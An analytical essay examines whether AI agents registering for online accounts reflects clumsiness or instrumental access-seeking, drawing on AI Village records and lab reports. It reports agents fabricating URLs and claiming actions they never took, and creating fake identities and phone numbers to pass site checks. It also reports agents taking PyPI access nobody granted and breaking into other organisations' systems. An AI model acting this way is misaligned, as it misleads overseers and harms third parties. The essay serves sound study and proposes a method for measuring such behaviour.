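AI Digest's staff can watch every session live, but according to the AI Village FAQ they "strongly avoid intervening". An agent might take this as consent to whatever it is doing.

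Village staff's silence about an agent's action isn't reliable evidence that they consented to it, because they may not know about it and may not object even if they disapprove. Staff write that there is a great deal they "don't dig into or notice", and their policy is to hold back. For example, after agents emailed non-profits in October 2025, Binksmith wrote that staff probably should have acted when the emails began.

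Staff have also endorsed particular accounts by helping with them. Zak paid to upgrade the Typeform account, and Binksmith tweeted the code for Sonnet 4.5's Moltbook account. These actions are much better evidence of consent than a lack of objections in the chat.

AI Digest chose to let the agents act freely on the internet while it watched. It therefore has to answer to outsiders for the accounts they opened, including those its instructions did not mention and those it would not have approved. But an agent cannot treat its operator's responsibility as permission to open an account.

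The April 2026 approval tool removed this ambiguity for messages, because an agent that has not received an answer does not have permission to send one. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that month that the rule covered "every single piece of proactive outreach". The rule does not mention registration, so that remains as ambiguous as before.

### Clumsiness or access-seeking

These cases can be read in two ways. On the clumsiness reading, the agents used ordinary means to pursue the goals their operators had assigned and made mistakes along the way. On the access-seeking reading, agents are beginning to gain accounts and access that nobody granted them. This does not require malice. Some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to collect money, access and influence because these are useful for almost any goal, and call such aims instrumental subgoals.

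*My pitch for the AI Village* suggests that models with different long-term goals might pursue similar subgoals, comparable to human drives for power, status and money. It also suggests that they might become more erratic the longer they run.

If the agents were clumsy, they would open accounts when a task called for them and lose or abandon them afterwards. They would mostly be open about being AIs, and would persist no more at a login page than anywhere else. If they were seeking access, they would keep accounts after the task ended, hide that they were AIs when it helped them get in, and look for ways around a refusal instead of asking someone.

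The Village agents did not hold on to their accounts after a goal ended. In January 2026 they discovered that they had no login for any large social network, although several had opened Twitter accounts the year before. Many had also abandoned their Substacks within days. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a list in its memory of discussion threads to avoid. According to Tekofsky, it had noticed that the agents were mostly talking to themselves on sites for AIs.

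This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent that loses its passwords when it shortens its notes can't hoard accounts even if it tries. Staff expect "smarter and more strategic AIs" to get better at remembering useful things. Some accounts have already lasted. Claude Opus 4.5 was still using its Substack in August 2026, about nine months after the goal that called for it, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept the play money it had borrowed on Manifold when the lender wanted it back. But there is no published sign that either agent used its account to gain access to anything else.

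Most Village accounts showed who was behind them, including the JustGiving page for Malaria Consortium and the account Claude Sonnet 4.6 used on the EA Forum. Agents invented human names in 2025, but those appeared in emails to venues.

Tekofsky and colleagues also reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of intentional deception. They found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The agents reported fake URLs or actions they had never taken, so they seem to have been covering up unfinished work rather than trying to gain access to anything. The figure is a minimum, since an agent can deceive people without stating its intention.

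Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models created fake GitHub identities during security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. However, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four incidents the company investigated. A model can therefore mislead a website while leaving its operator a complete record. In one possible exception, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm from the PyPI run if researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

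GPT-4o ran into Reddit's network block on several days, and o1 kept returning to the same Twitter screen. These retries are weak evidence that the agents wanted accounts, because the early agents repeated failed actions of every kind. GPT-4.1, for example, tried one broken document link about 40 times, even though this wouldn't have gained it access to anything.

Mythos 5 persisted differently, switching methods whenever one failed. Anthropic wrote that a human participant going to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just an evaluation. Even so, every step was aimed at completing the exercise, and Anthropic saw no evidence that the model had a goal of its own.

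The Village agents often asked people for help, which is consistent with clumsiness. However, most of these requests were for help with things the agents couldn't do themselves. An agent that asks someone to solve a CAPTCHA has usually already decided that it should have the account, as Kuro had with GitHub. The clearest requests for permission came only after staff told the agents to ask for it.

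An experiment described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* shows that it can be hard to predict when an agent will ask for help. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 the accounts it needed and told it to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. When the agent could not find its Apple login details, it asked the researchers for help. But when Apple's review form required a phone number, the agent made one up from a range reserved for fiction, and Apple approved the app.

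The researchers had said they would judge the agent on how much avoidable human input it needed, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number. If so, an operator who counts requests for help against an agent may get false answers on forms instead. The agent already had its developer account, so it was not seeking new access, but it did make up an answer to get through a website's check, as an access-seeking agent would.

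Agents also need a way to stop a task. Anthropic's September report describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that could not abort its task and then broke into other organisations' systems.

Clumsiness explains the Village cases well, and there is no clear case of an agent collecting accounts because accounts are useful in general. The PyPI case supports a weaker form of the access-seeking reading, since it shows that an agent with an ordinary task can take access nobody gave it because the access would help.

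The two readings may also overlap. o3 at Hacker News and Mythos 5 at PyPI both needed an account for an assigned task and ran into a sign-up check. o3 missed a checkbox and spent an hour waiting for an email, while Mythos 5 worked through the obstacles until it had the account. Part of the difference is skill. If lack of skill limited the earlier agents, their record offers little reassurance about more capable ones. Training could make capable agents behave better, and newer Claude models did behave better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated exercise, though not reliably.

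### What the cases cannot show

Nobody has counted all the sign-ups. The table's 11 entries cover only those that somebody wrote about, and people write about accounts that fail, cause trouble or make a good story. A harmless account used as intended would rarely get a mention. AI Village staff say they can publicise only a fraction of what their agents do.

The gaps are probably larger elsewhere. Private operators' cases come mostly from the agents' own posts, and the AWS case comes from a company with a product to sell. Tom Smith's article about that case cites a survey of 235 security leaders at large companies, in which 86% said they did not enforce access policies for AI identities. Saviynt, a security company with an interest in the result, co-published the survey. But if the figure is even roughly right, many companies would not notice an agent enabling a service with an employee's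 keys.

The table therefore can't be used to estimate a rate, such as two unauthorised sign-ups in 11. Tekofsky calls events in the Village existence proofs for this reason, and adds that another run might turn out quite differently. *Open-World Evaluations* similarly warns that, in small studies generally, a single success shows that an agent can do something but is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. It adds that reviewers can miss important behaviour in very long logs.

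Researchers could use the Village's transcripts to count how many sign-ups the agents' instructions covered and how many went beyond them. AI Digest opened the transcripts to researchers in 2026. It says the dataset contains about 37,000 computer sessions, each with the goal the agent gave for it, along with 165,000 memory entries and about 45 Village goals with their start and end times. Applicants describe their intended use, and staff review each request by hand. Users must agree not to train AI systems on the data without permission and not to try to identify anyone in it.

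A researcher counting sign-ups should record failed attempts separately from accounts that opened, and should count pressing "Sign in with Google" on a new site as a sign-up. Searching the session goals for phrases such as "create account" would find the obvious cases but miss an agent that registered somewhere halfway through another task, so the search would also have to cover the individual turns within each session.

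Searching every session with software would be better than reading sessions at random. If one session in 100 included a sign-up, there would be about 370 such sessions in the whole dataset, but only about 10 in a random sample of 1,000. Reading a random sample of the sessions the software passed over would then give an estimate of how many sign-ups it had missed. The screenshots would show whether an account really opened, which matters because agents misreport.

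The researcher could then match each sign-up with the goal at the time. The dataset's changelog gives dates for changes to the agents' prompts and tools, so it should show which of the operator's rules applied. The memory entries would show how long each account stayed in an agent's notes after the goal had ended, which would be a direct test of hoarding. Two people should judge independently whether a goal covered an account, since people could disagree about cases like the blog comments.

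A researcher would still lack some of the evidence. AI Digest has removed passwords and keys and replaced some screenshots that showed personal information, and registration forms are likely to contain such details. The public release omits the exact prompts, although AI Digest may share them separately with vetted researchers. An agent that registers from the command line may leave no useful screenshot. The researcher would also have to find each site's terms as they stood on the day of the sign-up, and would mostly not know why sites suspended accounts.

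Even a perfect count would cover only the Village, where staff supply the first accounts, publish the records and tell agents to ask before contacting strangers. It would not measure how often agents running on private servers or employees' laptops register for accounts.
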